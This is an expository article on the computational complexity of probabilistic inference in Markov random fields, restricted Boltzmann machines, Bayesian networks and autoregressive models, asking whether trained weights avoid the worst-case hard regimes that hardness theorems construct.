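# Whether trained models avoid the worst-case hard regimes of probabilistic inference

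## Markov random fields, inference and the question about trained models

Probabilistic inference means working out what a probability distribution implies from the numbers that specify it, such as how likely an event is, how likely it becomes given another event, or what a typical outcome looks like. Computer scientists have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can do this for some settings of those numbers. The settings in the proofs are artificial, constructed so that anyone who could answer questions about the distribution could also solve a problem known to be hard. The numbers in a machine-learning model, its weights, come from gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts them to fit data. Whether the theorems have any bearing on trained models is unsettled, and it matters to anyone who hopes to predict a model's behaviour from its weights instead of testing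 it on examples.

### The models

Most of the theorems concern Markov random fields. A Markov random field (MRF) is a distribution over many variables that comes from multiplying local weight functions and dividing by a normalising constant. Picture a graph with one variable at each node. Each edge carries a function $w_{uv}$, which takes the values of the two variables at its ends and returns a number that is zero or positive. The probability of a whole configuration $x$ is then

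$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{(u,v)} w_{uv}(x_u, x_v), \qquad Z = \sum_{x}\prod_{(u,v)} w_{uv}(x_u, x_v).$$

The constant $Z$, called the partition function, is the sum of the products over all configurations. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan use this edge-by-edge form in *The Complexity of Distinguishing Markov Random Fields*. The general definition, which Dai and Du (2026) give in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, also allows weight functions on larger groups of nodes, provided every pair in the group shares an edge.

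Simple local rules can make $Z$ hard to compute. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1, and each edge has weight 0 if both its ends are 1 and weight 1 otherwise. A configuration then has nonzero weight exactly when no two neighbours are both 1. The nodes set to 1 in such a configuration form an independent set, so $Z$ counts the independent sets in the graph. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even approximating this count is NP-hard (a term explained below) in general.

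The Ising model is the MRF that physicists devised for magnets. Its variables, the spins, take the values +1 and −1, and its formula is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \sum_i h_i x_i\Big).$$

The coupling $J_{ij}$ favours agreement between spins $i$ and $j$ when it is positive (the ferromagnetic case) and disagreement when it is negative (the antiferromagnetic case). The field $h_i$ biases spin $i$ toward one of its two values. Machine learning researchers use the physicists' term energy, $E(x)$, for the negative of the exponent, so low energy means high probability.

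A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is an MRF with two layers. The visible units $x$ stand for the data, the hidden units $h$ carry correlations between them, and couplings run only between the layers:

$$p(x,h) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_j b_j h_j + \sum_i x_i\big(a_i + \sum_j w_{ij}h_j\big)\Big).$$

Summing over $h$ gives the distribution of the visible units alone. *Three Learning Stages and Accuracy-Efficiency Tradeoff of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Dabelow and Ueda, 2022) uses units with values 0 and 1. Relabelling these values as −1 and +1 changes the parameters but not the family of distributions.

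### Three spins in a triangle

Suppose three spins have no fields and each pair is coupled with strength −1. The couplings favour opposite values in every pair, but each spin has only two possible values, so at least one pair must have the same value.

There are eight configurations. In two of them all three spins agree, every product $x_i x_j$ is +1, the exponent is −3, and the weight is exp(−3), about 0.05. In the other six, one spin differs from its two neighbours. One pair agrees and two pairs disagree, the exponent is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and the weight is exp(1), about 2.72. Hence

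$$Z = 2e^{-3} + 6e^{1} \approx 0.10 + 16.31 \approx 16.4,$$

and all three spins agree with probability 0.10/16.4, about 0.6%.

Inference means answering any question of this sort from the parameters. One task is to compute a marginal, the probability that one variable takes some value. Here each spin is +1 half the time, by symmetry. Another is to compute a conditional probability. For example, if the first two spins are +1, the third is +1 with probability exp(−3)/(exp(−3) + exp(1)), about 1.8%. Other tasks are to find the most likely configuration (here a six-way tie, at 16.6% each), to compute $Z$, or to draw a sample from the distribution.

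Most of these tasks reduce to computing the partition function $Z$. We get a marginal or conditional probability by fixing some of the variables, summing over the rest, and dividing one such sum by another. Dai and Du describe conditioning as keeping the energy the same and changing only the normalising constant. Estimating $Z$ and drawing approximately fair samples are related closely enough that hardness proofs for estimation carry over to sampling.

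Finding the most likely configuration is instead a search problem, because $Z$ cancels when one compares two candidates. Domke (2013), in *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference*, warns that with many variables even the most likely configuration can have a tiny probability, so it need not resemble anything the model usually produces.

With 100 spins the sum for $Z$ has 2^100 terms, about 10^30. A machine that added a billion terms a second would need some three thousand times the age of the universe. But the length of a sum does not prove that the sum is hard. If the graph is a tree, a simple recursion from the leaves inwards gets the exact answer quickly. An RBM offers a partial shortcut of its own. Once the hidden units have fixed values, the visible units no longer interact, and the sum over them splits into a product with one factor per unit:

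$$\sum_x \exp\Big(\sum_i x_i\big(a_i + \sum_j w_{ij}h_j\big)\Big) = \prod_i \Big(1 + e^{a_i + \sum_j w_{ij}h_j}\Big).$$

Dabelow and Ueda note that the same trick works with the layers swapped, so computation time grows exponentially only with the size of the smaller layer. With 784 visible units and 20 hidden ones, the calculation takes about a million such products, which a computer can do quickly, but with 500 hidden units it takes 2^500, which is infeasible. A hardness theorem has to rule out every shortcut of this kind, including undiscovered ones.

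### Gibbs sampling and mixing time

When the sum is out of reach, the usual recourse is a Markov chain. Gibbs sampling starts from any configuration, picks a variable, redraws it from its conditional distribution given the current values of all the others, and repeats. (The version that redraws one variable at a time also goes by the name of Glauber dynamics.) Each redraw is cheap because $Z$ cancels. In an Ising model, spin $i$ comes up +1 with probability

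$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-2(\sum_{j} J_{ij}x_j + h_i)\big)},$$

which depends only on the spins coupled to it. On the triangle, a spin whose neighbours are both +1 comes up +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(4)), the same 1.8% as before. If its neighbours differ, the redraw is a fair coin toss. In an RBM the hidden units are independent of one another given the visible ones, and the other way round, so the sampler can redraw a whole layer at once and alternate between the two.

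If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each configuration about as often as $p(x)$ prescribes. The mixing time measures how long this takes. It is the number of steps the chain needs, from its worst starting point, for the distribution of its state to come close to $p(x)$, meaning that no event has a noticeably different probability under the two distributions.

Mixing times vary enormously. If the triangle's couplings change from −1 to +5, the correct distribution puts almost half its mass on all three spins up and almost half on all three down. A Gibbs chain that starts with every spin up flips one with probability 1/(1 + exp(20)) at each step, roughly one in 485 million. Anyone watching it for a million steps would almost certainly conclude that the spins are always up. Yet the exact answer still requires summing only eight terms. Slow mixing shows that one algorithm is slow on one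 model, and another algorithm may solve the same problem easily.

Dabelow and Ueda distinguish the mixing time from the autocorrelation time. The autocorrelation time applies after the chain has reached its target distribution, and measures roughly how many successive samples are equivalent to one independent sample.

### Models that need no partition function

The Ising model and the RBM are energy-based models, so their parameters define probabilities only up to the partition function. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) explains that such models are attractive because the energy can be almost any function, including any neural network, as long as the total weight is finite. But computing exact probabilities and drawing exact samples is generally intractable.

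Autoregressive models avoid the problem by construction. They put the variables in an order and produce them one after another:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}).$$

Each factor is a distribution over the few values that one variable can take, so it is easy to normalise. Multiplying the factors gives the exact probability of a configuration. Drawing the variables in turn gives a fair sample in one pass, without waiting for a Markov chain to mix. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) describes a normalised model as an energy-based model whose normalising constant is always 1.

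Large language models are autoregressive, so a theorem about the partition function of an Ising model does not apply to them directly. Sampling from them is easy, but other inference problems can still be hard. For example, computing the probability of a text's first word given its last involves summing over every possible text between them.

### Why training needs inference

Maximum-likelihood training looks for the parameters that make the data as probable as possible. For an energy-based model, the log-probability of a data point $x$ is $-E(x) - \log Z$. Differentiating the energy is routine. The trouble lies in $\log Z$, because $Z$ depends on the parameters too. Song and Kingma go through the calculation, which for discrete variables and a parameter $\theta$ reads

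$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_x e^{-E(x)}\Big(-\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}\Big) = \sum_x p(x)\Big(-\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own distribution. For an Ising coupling, $-\partial E/\partial J_{ij}$ is just $x_i x_j$, and the gradient of the average log-likelihood becomes

$$\langle x_i x_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle x_i x_j\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

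Training compares how often two spins agree in the data with how often they agree in the model, and adjusts their coupling to reduce the difference.

For example, in the triangle with couplings of −1, any given pair agrees about 33.7% of the time, so the model's average of $x_1x_2$ is about −0.325. Suppose the pair agrees exactly half the time in the data, giving an average of 0. The gradient is then +0.325, and training raises the coupling from −1 towards 0.

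Computing the average under the data takes one pass over the data. Computing the average under the model requires inference, which must be repeated after every step because the parameters have changed. Domke explains that this gradient can't be computed exactly in reasonable time on graphs that are far from tree-like. Practitioners therefore approximate it, often with contrastive divergence, which starts a Gibbs chain at a data point and runs it for only a few steps. This biases the gradient. Autoregressive models avoid the problem because they are normalised, which makes the average under the model zero by construction.

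Training's dependence on inference is one reason to suspect that inference in trained models might be easier than the theorems suggest. An exact gradient step requires solving inference at the current parameters, so a training run that follows exact gradients can only pass through parameters where inference was solved. In practice, though, training these models mostly uses approximate gradients, for which the argument is much weaker.

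### Hard in the worst case, hard on average

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. A standard example asks whether any input makes a given Boolean circuit output 1. Such an input serves as the proof, and it is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

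RP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient randomized algorithm can answer with no errors when the true answer is "no" and with at least an even chance of being right when it is "yes". Repeating the run makes the remaining error as small as one likes. Calling a task infeasible "unless NP = RP" means that an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. Hardly anyone in the field expects that to happen. The phrase often appears in results about sampling because samplers are randomized algorithms.

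These statements are about the worst case. A problem is worst-case hard if no efficient algorithm is right on every instance, even if hard instances are rare. Average-case hardness is a stronger condition, defined for a particular distribution over instances. It requires that no efficient algorithm be right on most instances drawn from that distribution. For yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time, *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) requires that no efficient algorithm do significantly better than one half.

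Average-case hardness implies worst-case hardness, but the converse fails, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) stresses. According to *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022), many central NP-complete problems (NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) become easier when the input is somewhat regular, so for many natural distributions the average case must be exponentially easier than the worst case. Some random instances do seem hard, however. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai linked the hardness of random instances of one lattice problem to the worst-case hardness of three others, and modern cryptography builds on that link. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes it as a major open question whether a worst-case assumption such as P ≠ NP (that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm)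 guarantees any average-case hardness within NP.

### The question

The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues uses a model that was not trained on data. Its weights encode a Boolean circuit, and a fair sample from the model would almost always reveal an input that satisfies the circuit. Training instead starts from small random weights and adjusts them to better fit images, text or measurements. The final weights depend on the data, the architecture, the algorithm and chance. Training therefore defines a distribution over instances, as average-case complexity requires, but that distribution has no formula that a theorist could use in a proof.

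Inference can be hard even when a model's parameters look ordinary. *Information Theoretic Properties of Markov Random Fields, and their Algorithmic Applications* (2017) reports that in some MRFs a critical temperature, which is a threshold in the overall strength of the couplings, also separates easy approximate sampling from hard. Training can strengthen couplings past such a threshold if doing so fits the data better.

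The weights of a trained model are, in principle, a complete description of what it will do. The theorems show that for certain weights, chosen by an adversary, no efficient method can extract answers from that description. Training selects weights for other reasons, so the question is whether it avoids these hard cases and, if it does, whether that is by necessity or by luck.

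## What the worst-case hardness theorems prove and how their parameters are built

The earliest hardness proofs for inference concern Bayesian networks, close relatives of MRFs. A Bayesian network arranges its variables in a directed graph with no cycles. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and a table lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a configuration:

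$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

An autoregressive model is a Bayesian network in which each variable's parents are all the earlier variables. Other Bayesian networks also need no partition function and are easy to sample by drawing each variable after its parents, but inference in them can still be hard.

### Formulas inside Bayesian networks

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logical formula, and a homework problem in the University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment 4* asks students to build such a network. The formula is a set of clauses that must all be true, each joining three terms with "or". In the network, each variable of the formula is a fair coin with no parents, each clause has a node that is 1 exactly when the clause is true, and a final node is 1 exactly when all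 the clause nodes are. The marginal probability that the final node is 1 is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2 to the power of the number of variables.

For the formula "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)", the assignments 000 and 110 fail and the other six succeed, so the marginal is 6/8. Anyone who could compute such marginals exactly could count satisfying assignments. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that complexity theorists believe counting satisfying assignments is much harder than finding out whether any exist.

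Whether approximate inference is easier than exact inference depends on how the error is measured. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes absolute error (the estimate lies within 0.01 of the truth, for example) from relative error (it lies within a factor of 1.01). Estimating a marginal with small absolute error is easy by drawing samples and counting. Suppose, though, that the formula has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment. The marginal is 2^-100, and the sampler will return 0. The absolute error is tiny, but the estimate wrongly implies that the formula is unsatisfiable. Guaranteeing a relative error requires distinguishing 2^-100 from 0, so computing such an estimate is NP-hard whatever the permitted factor.

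Conditional probabilities are hard to approximate even when an absolute error is allowed. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below 1/2. Always answering 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so the theorem rules out any guaranteed improvement on ignoring the network. As Kwisthout points out, their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per node. Randomization does not help either, since an efficient randomized algorithm with such a guarantee would put all of NP inside RP. Sampling fails in the formula network because observing that the final node is 1 leaves only the satisfying assignments, and a sampler that discards draws in which the final node is 0 may discard every draw.

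Counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for many simple classes of formulas. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves this for monotone formulas, which contain no "not", even if the clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times. For most of the restricted classes the paper studies, approximating the count is intractable too. Making every variable true satisfies any monotone formula, so counting can be hard even when finding one satisfying assignment is trivial.

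Apart from the fair coins, the tables in these proofs contain only zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that the hardness result covers networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and they give an efficient randomized algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities. Their condition uses the local variance bound. Each value of a variable has a ratio, its largest probability in the table divided by its smallest, and the bound is the largest of these ratios in the network. If the probability that a variable is 1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 as its parents change, the ratio for that value is 3. A node that computes a logical "or" has a zero in its table, so its ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle to efficient inference.

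Kwisthout reports, however, that the 1997 algorithm is efficient only when the number of observed variables is also bounded. With unlimited evidence, approximation stays NP-hard for every local variance bound above 1, even when the tables depend only very slightly on the parents. Presumably many weak clues can together determine what a single deterministic clue determines alone. Mild parameters therefore do not guarantee easy inference if a query may condition on many variables.

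### A circuit turned into a Markov random field

For MRFs, Bogdanov and colleagues gave a proof in which every weight is explicit. They studied how to reconstruct a model from samples when some of its nodes are hidden, and reduced the task to two simpler problems. Both use the statistical distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

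The input to DIST is a pair of MRFs and a set of visible nodes. The two distributions over the visible nodes are guaranteed to be either at most 1/3 apart or at least 2/3 apart, and the solver must decide which. In SAMP, the distributions are at least 1/3 apart. The solver can also draw any number of independent samples from one of the two models, and must identify that model with probability above 2/3.

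An efficient deterministic algorithm for DIST would imply P = NP, and an efficient randomized one would imply NP = RP (Theorem 1). An efficient randomized algorithm for SAMP would also imply NP = RP (Theorem 2). Both theorems hold even if every variable is 0 or 1 and every node has at most three neighbours. The assumption can't be weakened, because Bogdanov and colleagues also prove the converse, that both problems have efficient algorithms if NP = RP. A further theorem covers models that are easy to sample, under a stronger assumption.

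Both proofs use the same lemma. Given any Boolean circuit with n inputs, an efficient procedure constructs an MRF of degree 3 in which n special nodes represent those inputs. If at least one input makes the circuit output 1, the distribution of the special nodes is within statistical distance 2^-n of the uniform distribution over all inputs that make it output 1.

The construction starts from a circuit with s gates, counting each input as a gate. Each gate has at most two input wires and one output wire, so there are at most eight ways to assign values to its wires. The MRF has a group of 8s cloned nodes for each assignment that each gate permits. When all the nodes in a group are 1, the gate has that assignment. The output gate has groups only for assignments in which it outputs 1.

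Two kinds of edge hold the model together. Inner edges join the clones of a group in a ring, and outer edges run between groups that contradict each other. Their weight functions are

$$w_{\text{in}}(a,b)=\begin{cases}1 & a=b=0\\ 2 & a=b=1\\ 0 & a\neq b\end{cases}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{out}}(a,b)=\begin{cases}0 & a=b=1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The inner function forces all clones in a group to take the same value, since any disagreement multiplies the total weight by 0. If all the nodes in a ring are 1, it also doubles the weight at every edge of the ring. The outer function prevents two contradictory groups from both being on. Two groups contradict each other if they belong to the same gate, or if they belong to connected gates and give different values to a shared wire.

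The clones also keep the degree of every node to at most three. There are at most 8s groups, so each one contradicts fewer than 8s others, and each contradiction can use a different clone. Every node then has two neighbours in its ring and at most one outside it. Earlier proofs also cloned nodes, but they joined every clone of a node to every clone of its neighbours, so the degree grew with the size of the circuit.

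A circuit with two inputs and one AND gate is small enough to check by hand. Counting the inputs as gates, it has three gates, so each group has 24 clones. Each input has two groups, for the values 0 and 1. The AND gate is the output gate, so it has just one group, in which both inputs and the output are 1. That makes five groups and 120 variables. The only satisfying input is (1, 1). The corresponding configuration switches on one group per gate and passes 72 inner edges with weight 2, so its total weight is 2^72.

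Other configurations also have nonzero weight. For example, switching the AND group off and setting both inputs to 0 gives a weight of 2^48. If W stands for 2^24, the configurations that do not represent a satisfying input have a total weight of 6W² + 5W + 1, while the one that does has a weight of W³. The ratio is about 6/W, or one part in 2.8 million. A fair sample from this MRF therefore almost always has the groups for "first input is 1" and "second input is 1" switched on.

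With 10 gates, each group has 80 clones. A satisfying input switches on one group for each gate and gets weight 2^(10·80) = 2^800. Any other configuration leaves at least one gate with no group switched on. If it switches on groups for k gates, it has at most eight choices for each of them, and each one contributes a factor of 2^80. The total weight of all such configurations is therefore at most

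$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{10}{k}\,(8\cdot 2^{80})^k\;\le\;2^{10}\cdot 8^{10}\cdot 2^{720}\;=\;2^{760}.$$

This is 2^-40 of the weight of a single satisfying input, less than one part in a trillion. Leaving a gate undecided reduces the weight by a factor of 2^80, and the additional freedom can offset at most a factor of 2^40. Since every satisfying input has the same weight, the distribution is nearly uniform over them.

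Bogdanov and colleagues derive the theorems from the lemma using circuits that have at least one satisfying input and whose satisfying inputs either all begin with 1 or all begin with 0. It is NP-hard to decide which case holds. The lemma turns such a circuit into an MRF in which the node for the first input bit is almost surely 1 or almost surely 0. For DIST, they compare this node's distribution with that of a trivial model whose visible node is always 1. The two distributions are almost identical if the satisfying inputs begin with 1 and almost disjoint if they begin with 0.

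The hardness proof for SAMP uses a second MRF, built from the same circuit with its first input flipped. One of the two models then outputs almost only zeros and the other almost only ones. The solver can receive a stream of zeros, which is trivial to generate, and must decide which model it came from. The samples don't help, because the whole difficulty is deducing from the weights what a single node does. The same argument applies to ordinary inference, since estimating that node's marginal with any fixed error below 1/2 would also identify the model.

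The weights in this proof are all 0, 1 or 2, so none is unusually large. However, a weight of 0 corresponds to infinite energy, which an Ising model with finite couplings can only approximate with a large penalty. The difficulty comes mainly from the connections between variables, which copy a circuit gate by gate. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* (2018) stresses that the construction needs at least one hidden variable for each gate, with couplings among the hidden variables, and calls the hard instances highly complex. An RBM has no couplings among its hidden units, so the lemma does not settle whether RBMs are hard.

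### Restricted Boltzmann machines with large weights

RBMs are also hard, by a different argument. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* (Long and Servedio, 2010) considers RBMs with n visible and n hidden units, all taking values −1 or +1, and a matrix A of couplings between the layers. It proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the probability of a given visible configuration x to within a factor of e^(Kn), for any constant K. For n = 100 and K = 1, that factor is about 10^43.

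The sum over the hidden units splits into a product, so one can compute the ratio of the probabilities of two visible configurations exactly, and only Z is intractable. From this, Long and Servedio draw the stronger conclusion that, for a bad matrix, no choice of x makes the probability easier to estimate, because an estimate for any single x would yield an estimate of Z.

To show that Z is hard, they relate it to an optimisation problem. Let ‖A‖ stand for the largest value that the exponent can take,

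$$\|A\|=\max_{h,x}\sum_{i,j}h_iA_{ij}x_j .$$

Noga Alon and Assaf Naor had proved in 2004 that approximating ‖A‖ within a certain constant factor is NP-hard. The sum for Z has 4^n terms, none of them larger than e^‖A‖, and at least one of them equals e^‖A‖. Hence

$$e^{\|A\|}\;\le\; Z\;\le\; 4^n e^{\|A\|},$$

and the logarithm of Z equals ‖A‖ to within n ln 4, about 1.39n. Multiplying all the couplings by a large number increases ‖A‖ in proportion and leaves this margin unchanged. Once the couplings are strong enough, estimating Z amounts to solving the optimisation problem.

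Suppose that n is 100 and that it is hard to tell matrices with ‖A‖ above 20,000 from matrices with ‖A‖ below 19,800. Z is above e^20,000 in the first case and, because the margin is 139, below e^19,939 in the second. A good estimate of Z would separate the two cases, so Z is hard to estimate. If all the couplings are divided by 20, the thresholds become 1,000 and 990, and Z is above e^1,000 in the first case and below e^1,129 in the second. These ranges overlap, so the argument no longer works. Such RBMs might still be hard, since another proof could cover them.

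The theorem therefore comes with a condition on the weights. The hardness holds for RBMs whose couplings may be as large as ψ(n), where ψ is any function that grows faster than n, such as n ln n. For 784 visible units, enough for a 28-by-28-pixel image, n ln n is about 5,200. A coupling of only 5 makes two otherwise free units agree with odds of about 22,000 to 1.

But ψ(n) is an upper bound, and the hard matrices may lie far below it. The argument requires a large total exponent, which could in principle come from many small couplings. In a 100 by 100 matrix, 10,000 couplings of size 2 could add up to 20,000. The theorem therefore does not by itself imply that an RBM needs very large individual weights to be hard.

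Long and Servedio also prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can take the parameters of an RBM and output a circuit that turns random bits into samples within statistical distance 1/12 of the RBM's distribution. They adapt a 1986 argument by Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. If such an algorithm existed, one could draw many samples and record which value the first visible unit takes more often, and how often. One could then clamp the unit to that value by attaching an extra hidden unit with very large weights, and repeat the process for each remaining visible unit. The product of the recorded frequencies would estimate the probability of the resulting configuration to within a factor of 2^n. The configuration's unnormalized probability is easy to compute by summing over the hidden units, and dividing it by this estimate would give Z to within the same factor, which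 the earlier theorem rules out.

*Hardness of Identity Testing for Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Potts models* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2020) later added identity testing to the list of hard tasks. In this relative of SAMP, the solver must check samples from an unknown model against a model with known parameters.

When Long and Servedio wrote, RBMs were already widely and successfully used as building blocks for deep networks. They took their hardness theorems as a reason to find out why RBMs work in practice. They suggest that one reason may be that real-world RBMs tend to have even smaller parameters than the RBMs they construct, and they cite a 2009 analysis by Yoshua Bengio and Olivier Delalleau that seems to fit. This is a conjecture, and they did not measure any trained RBMs.

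### What follows for a trained model

Each of these theorems shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some parameters. The proofs don't estimate how common such parameters are, so the theorems would still hold if only one setting in 10^100 were hard.

The existence of some hard RBMs is enough to refute a claim about all distributions. Flamich and Wells (2024) asked in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* whether a general-purpose method could turn uniform random draws into approximate samples from any target distribution, in time polynomial in a standard measure of how far the target is from uniform. For an RBM on M units, that measure is at most M, so the method would sample every RBM efficiently, which Long and Servedio had ruled out unless RP = NP. This argument works even if the only hard RBMs have strange weights, so it doesn't show that a particular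 RBM trained on photographs is hard to sample.

The theorems also concern families of models that grow without limit, whereas a trained model has a fixed number of weights. For one fixed model and a finite list of questions, a fast algorithm always exists, because a program could print the right answers from a stored list. This is true even if nobody knows the answers, so "no efficient algorithm" is not a meaningful claim about a single model. Long and Servedio's proof therefore works only "for all sufficiently large n", and they give no numerical value for the constant that determines how large n must be.

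Inference in the ten-gate MRF is easy, even though the model has up to 6,400 variables and all of its weights come from a hardness proof. A circuit with ten gates has at most nine inputs, so anyone who recognised the circuit in the wiring could try all 512 possibilities in an instant. The same approach is infeasible with a thousand inputs, and the lemma implies hardness only for growing circuits. The practical difficulty of one fixed model depends on how much computation the best method anyone can find requires. An asymptotic theorem gives a reason to be pessimistic about that amount but doesn't specify it.

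Each proof exhibits a family of parameters, chosen by an adversary, that is sufficient to make inference hard, and leaves open whether inference is hard for other parameters. Trained weights are not chosen by an adversary, but this does not show that inference in trained models is easy. That conclusion would also require that parameters are hard only when someone has made them so, and none of the proofs supports this.

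There are also reasons to doubt the third premise. The MRF that counts independent sets has no finely tuned weights, because every edge has the same weight function. It is still hard, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that it stays hard on graphs of bounded degree. The difficulty comes entirely from which nodes share an edge. Ordinary engineering also produces hard circuits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a fixed 600-digit number has that number's factors as its satisfying inputs. The lemma turns this circuit into an MRF whose fair samples reveal the factors. No known algorithm for ordinary computers finds factors of that size efficiently, even though multiplication was not designed to be difficult to undo.

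The proofs do not show whether training produces hard parameters, so the theorems do not rule out predicting a trained model from its weights.

To make the optimistic argument sound, one would have to name a property of the parameters, prove that inference is easy for every model that has it, and show that trained models do have it. For Bayesian networks, Kwisthout lists several candidates, including a small tree-width (roughly, a graph that is close to being a tree) for exact inference, and a small local variance bound together with few observed variables for approximate inference. The local variance bound can be read directly from the tables of a trained network. Dagum and a colleague had earlier used the dependence value, which measures how strongly the variables depend on one another once the evidence is known. A small dependence value guarantees efficient approximation, but Kwisthout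 observes that computing it normally requires the same conditional probabilities one wanted to approximate.

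## Which questions stay hard when sampling is easy

Language models and diffusion models (the usual image generators) can produce an output without computing a partition function. Deriving a language model's distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a global energy would require summing over every possible continuation. Dai and Du observe that an autoregressive model skips this sum because the network learns to output the result directly. Sampling is therefore computationally easy for every setting of the weights, including any an adversary might choose.

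Being able to sample easily from a model makes only some questions about it easy to answer. One can ask for the probability of an event to within a small absolute (additive) error or a small relative (multiplicative) error. One can also ask what produced an event, by sampling conditional on it. A multiplicative estimate or a conditional sample can be intractable even when ordinary samples and additive estimates are easy to get.

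### A hundred random bits and a circuit

Suppose an autoregressive model emits 100 fair random bits and then a final bit, which is 1 exactly when the first 100 satisfy a fixed Boolean circuit. Sampling takes 100 coin tosses and one evaluation of the circuit.

For any circuit, the probability that the output ends in 1 can be estimated by drawing 10,000 outputs and counting those that do. The standard error is at most √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005. If none of them ends in 1, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 0.0003.

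That bound does not determine whether a final 1 can occur. Its probability is either zero or at least 2^-100, so any estimate that is correct to within a multiplicative factor would distinguish the two cases, as with the formulas inside Bayesian networks. Computing such an estimate is therefore NP-hard, because it would decide whether the circuit is satisfiable.

The estimation problem stays hard even though real language models never assign a token a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the model outputs a wrong final bit with probability 2^-200. The total probability of a final 1 is then 2^-200 if the circuit is unsatisfiable and roughly 2^-100 or more if it is satisfiable, so a multiplicative estimate would still show whether the circuit is satisfiable.

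Sampling conditioned on a final 1 produces a random satisfying input. Rejection sampling, which discards every output that ends in 0, needs 1/p draws on average if a final 1 has probability p. It needs two draws if half of all inputs satisfy the circuit, and about 10^30 if only one does. Conditioning on the first 50 bits requires no extra draws, because generation can start from them.

Multiplicative estimates and conditional samples are both easy to get when the event is common. A million samples will estimate a probability of 1% to within about a hundredth of its value. Only rare events are difficult, but people routinely ask models to condition on them, since any particular page of text or left half of a photograph is extremely improbable.

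Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove theorems with a similar construction. Their model writes a random assignment to the variables of a formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the text ends there. Otherwise, the model adds one more token. The probability of the shorter length is therefore the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard. Finding the single most probable text is NP-hard in the same model, because each satisfying text is twice as probable as any other.

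This proof concerns an ordinary event, a text having a given length. Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines with a fixed number of syllables and to filling a gap between two given passages. Sampling fairly from left to right under such a constraint requires knowing, at each step, how likely each candidate token is to lead to a text that satisfies it. In a Markov model with few states, a simple recursion computes these probabilities. In a general autoregressive model, each token's probability can depend on all earlier tokens, so no such recursion is available.

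Pachet and Roy note that language models often miss a requested metre by one syllable, and they regard this as consistent with their theorems. This is weak evidence of hardness, because a model that generates from left to right without attempting exact conditioning would also miss, even if exact conditioning were easy. If one line in fifty from an ordinary model had twelve syllables, rejection sampling would need only about fifty tries. The theorems show that some autoregressive models are hard for every general method, but they don't show that an English-language model is one of them.

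### What an autoregressive model cannot represent

Guaranteeing that a model can be sampled quickly restricts which distributions it can fit. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider strings made of a logical formula followed by an assignment to its variables. A string of length n has weight (1/3)^(n+1) if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Scoring a string is easy because it only requires checking the assignment, but predicting the next bit after the formula is hard.

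To see why, take any formula φ and add a new first variable. Let the new formula be true if the first variable is 1 and φ is true, or if every variable is 0. The all-zeros assignment always satisfies it. If φ has k satisfying assignments, the new formula has k + 1, all equally likely, and k of them begin with 1. The bit after the formula is therefore 1 with probability k/(k + 1), which is 0 if φ is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise. A model that estimated this probability to within 0.2 would decide whether φ is satisfiable.

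Lin and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive model whose size and running time grow only polynomially with string length cannot represent this distribution, or even give positive probability to exactly the right strings. For another distribution, such a model cannot approximate even the nonzero next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor.

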